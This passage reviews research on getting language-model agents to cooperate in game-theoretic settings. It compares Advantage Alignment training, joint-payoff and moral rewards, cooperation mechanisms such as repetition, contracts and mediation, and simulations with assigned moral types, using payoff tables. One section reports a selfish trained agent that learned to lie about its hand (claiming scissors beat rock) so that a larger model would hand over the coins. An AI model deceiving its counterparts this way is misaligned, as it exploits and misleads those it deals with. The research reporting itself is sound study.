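A designer who wants language models to cooperate can change their reward, their instructions or the rules of the game. Reinforcement learning with a new reward, such as the model's own payoff plus half its partner's, changes the model's parameters. An instruction to give the partner's payoff half weight does not change the parameters and has no effect once it is removed. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses instructions, telling a model how much weight a person puts on the welfare of others.

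New rules change the payoffs from a model's moves but not the model itself. Suppose a contract in the donation game makes anyone who defects pay the partner 2. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating costs 1 but avoids the payment of 2, so even a selfish agent does better by 1 if it cooperates than if it defects, whatever its partner does.

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's parameters so that it reproduces given answers. It uses no reward, so the training doesn't depend on the payoffs from the model's own moves. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated what a selfish agent and *homo moralis* would choose in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o to give those answers.

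### How ordinary training removes cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether cooperative habits survive reinforcement learning. They trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The researchers called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about it.
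- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without sending messages. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see all the values. If they ask for more of an item than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins by the same rule, but each first receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, make their requests and then see each other's hands.

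In Trust-and-Split, social welfare is highest when the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, which gives the pair 100 per round, or 50 each on average. If both always ask for everything, each player gets five coins per round, worth 55 in total, or 27.5 per player on average. When the player with the losing hand takes a coin, it gains 1 and its partner loses 10, so a weight of w = 0.1 is enough to make it leave the coins to its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation is stable without repetition only if w is at least 2/3.

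The researchers first rewarded each model with its own payoff alone. Their algorithm plays several games from the same starting conditions and reinforces the moves from games that turned out better than the others. In all three games, every model ended up earning the payoffs of greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started above that level and drifted down to it. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even items they valued less than their partner did.

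Talking did not prevent this. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins anyway. The players can work out from honest messages who should get the coins, but a selfish player still has no reason to give them up.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is the amount by which the rewards that follow it exceed the average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

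own advantage + β × γ × (partner's advantage) × (faded sum of own earlier advantages),

where β sets the strength of the added part and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes older rounds count less.

Suppose defecting now has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent and −2 for its partner, and β × γ is 0.9. If the earlier rounds went well for the agent and the faded sum is 1, the result is 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, so the agent learns to defect less in such situations. If those rounds went badly and the sum is −1, the result is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, so the agent learns to defect more.

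Advantage Alignment counts the partner's gains positively after good rounds and negatively after bad ones. This teaches the agent to reciprocate, which a fixed weight w cannot do. The agent's reward is still its own payoff, so the method is a learning rule rather than an other-regarding reward term. Training requires the partner's advantages, but the trained model plays without them.

The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' payoffs, which is an other-regarding reward with w = 1, but reported this baseline only for Trust-and-Split. All agents in the table are versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, and the figures are average payoffs per round over eight training runs.

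| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Joint reward and joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Joint reward and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment and joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |

When paired with each other, agents with the joint reward came almost as close as possible to the efficient outcome. With a selfish partner, they earned only 17.5, less than the 25 they would have earned by asking for all the coins whenever they held the winning hand. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to selfish partners, but their retaliation lowered social welfare because it sent coins to the player that valued them less. A joint-reward agent and its selfish partner together earned 12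 more per round than an Advantage Alignment agent and its selfish partner.

If selection acted on individual payoff and pairs formed at random, selfish agents would do better than joint-reward agents in any mixture of the two. Based on the averages in the table, a few joint-reward agents could spread among selfish ones only if assortment exceeded about 0.31. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment would need no assortment to spread once they made up about 10 per cent of the population. These estimates are rough because results varied widely between training runs.

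In Split No-Comm, hand-written agents that cooperated unconditionally took the place of joint-reward agents. They earned 68.3 against constant defectors, which earned 141.7. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 82.0 against the same defectors, which earned 86.5. When paired with each other, the trained agents earned 109.8, about 86 per cent of the maximum, while two defectors paired together earned 82.5. The trained agents took advantage of the unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7.

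A prompt could not replace this training. When Piche and colleagues told untrained models to play tit-for-tat, the models did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

### Partners that learn to exploit

A fixed opponent, such as one that always defects, is a weak test because a real opponent may look for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore trained a selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose parameters they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller agent began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes claimed that its scissors beat rock, said that it therefore valued the coins more, and asked for most of them, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. The researchers had set GPT-OSS-120B to reason only briefly, so the result may not apply when it reasons for longer.

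When the researchers instead trained a selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. Cooperating gave it the highest payoff because the Advantage Alignment agent retaliated against greedy requests and then returned to cooperation.

Training against past versions of the agents helped sustain conditional cooperation, as in Baker's experiments with small networks. Half of all training games used an earlier version as the opponent. Without these versions, payoffs in Split No-Comm fell back to the greedy level. Without the added term, agents became greedy in all three games even when they trained against past versions. By contrast, Weis and colleagues had produced cooperation without any such term by mixing fixed strategies into the training pool.

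Advantage Alignment was unreliable even with the full method. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, training failed in all three runs and the model began to produce malformed text. The researchers tested only two-player games, so it is unknown whether Advantage Alignment works in larger groups, where retaliation also hurts cooperators.

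### Moral rewards in fine-tuning

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) had already trained a language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both players' payoffs as its reward. The model was Gemma2-2b, which has about two billion parameters. They trained other versions on their own payoff alone or on a norm against defecting on a partner that had just cooperated. They also showed that a moral reward could make a model unlearn selfish play it had learned in earlier training.

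The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated regardless of its opponent's last move, so a constant defector could exploit it, as it could any other agent with w = 1. A reward that only penalizes defecting against cooperators also gives no incentive to retaliate, because cooperating with a defector and defecting against one score the same.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) notes earlier findings that ethical constraints on language models can encourage cooperation but may leave the models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

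Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other matrix games and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, consider this weak evidence of generalisation because the training was long and the new games were so similar to the old one. A model could also carry over a habit of choosing the cooperative move without learning to seek the highest total payoff. Researchers can tell the two apart only in games where they lead to different choices, such as one in which mutual defection gives the highest total payoff.

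An and Du tested for broader transfer with 680 written moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. A larger language model labelled the action that utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics would favour, and they rewarded a small Qwen model for choosing and reasoning accordingly. The small model's alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology on scenarios it had not seen. But no one gains or loses anything in these scenarios, and there is no partner who could exploit the model. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply a moral theory in writing, but it doesn't test whether the model would give up its own payoff in a game.

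### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CoopEval* that a moral reward or prompt works only if the model's provider or user wants it. They instead tested rules that give selfish models a reason to cooperate. They told six language models to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma, a small traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

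With no change to the rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, even against copies of themselves. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. An instruction to maximise their own points overrode any cooperative habits the newer models had.

The researchers then tried four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, b = 2 and c = 1, so 0.8 is well above the 0.5 that tit-for-tat needs.
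- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent history. In a second version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. It might, for example, cooperate only if everyone delegates and otherwise defect.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

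For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan and the players voted on the proposals. Unlike the moral AI that Ao and Wu study, the mediator in the example can defect on people who do not use it. In the donation game, a player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 by not delegating.

The table shows how much of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation the models closed. The second column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps.

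| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection on individual payoff thus removed the little cooperation seen under the original rules, but led to almost full cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts, where models that handled the mechanism badly earned less and became rarer. This cooperation required no other-regarding reward. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and the others' expected behavior, and hardly ever mentioned inequality.

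Payoffs could differ widely between models even when the average was high. Under contracts, with all models equally common, Gemini without reasoning earned 14 per cent more than the gain from universal cooperation, while Claude earned 56 per cent of that gain.

Reputation did much worse than the theory of indirect reciprocity suggests. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and information about earlier partners lowered cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues gave the models records of past moves but no social norm, such as Stern Judging, for evaluating them. They suggest testing explicit norms.

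These results do not show that repetition alone would protect cooperation during training, since Tewolde and colleagues changed how common each model was but did not train any of them. Piche and colleagues' selfish learners ended up greedy even though their games were also repeated. Mediation and contracts also require someone to carry out the mediator's plan or enforce the payments. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

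### Simulations with assigned moral types

Researchers can also tell language models to act as characters with different moral outlooks and see which characters survive. Unlike agents trained with a reward that counts others' payoffs, these models receive no reward for following their assigned outlook. They act as they have learned such a character would. These simulations can show how fixed types fare against one another in a given environment, but not whether reinforcement learning would produce or preserve those types.

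Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, built a simulation of this kind, set in a hunter-gatherer society. Agents powered by GPT-5-mini gathered plants, hunted together, shared food, had children, and could rob or fight each other. Each run began with two agents of each of four types:

- selfish agents cared only about themselves;
- kin-focused agents also cared about their relatives;
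- reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others;
- universal agents cared about everyone.

Children always had the same type as their parents. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in a run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
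| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative partners for selfish ones and refused to work with them, while universal agents helped everyone and so could not make this mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal concern does best when judging others is difficult. The setting with less time to communicate gives this little support, because reciprocal agents survived in three of four runs and universal agents in two. A difference of one run in four could easily be chance.

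Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, but part of their disadvantage came from how the researchers defined them. Newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from their parents, but selfish agents did not look after their children. An agent that fed its own children and exploited everyone else would count as kin-focused, and that type survived most often in the baseline.

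The simulation also leaves out mutation, so no selfish agent can appear once only cooperative types remain. The survival of universal agents after the selfish ones die out therefore does not show that they are evolutionarily stable, because they never face new selfish agents.
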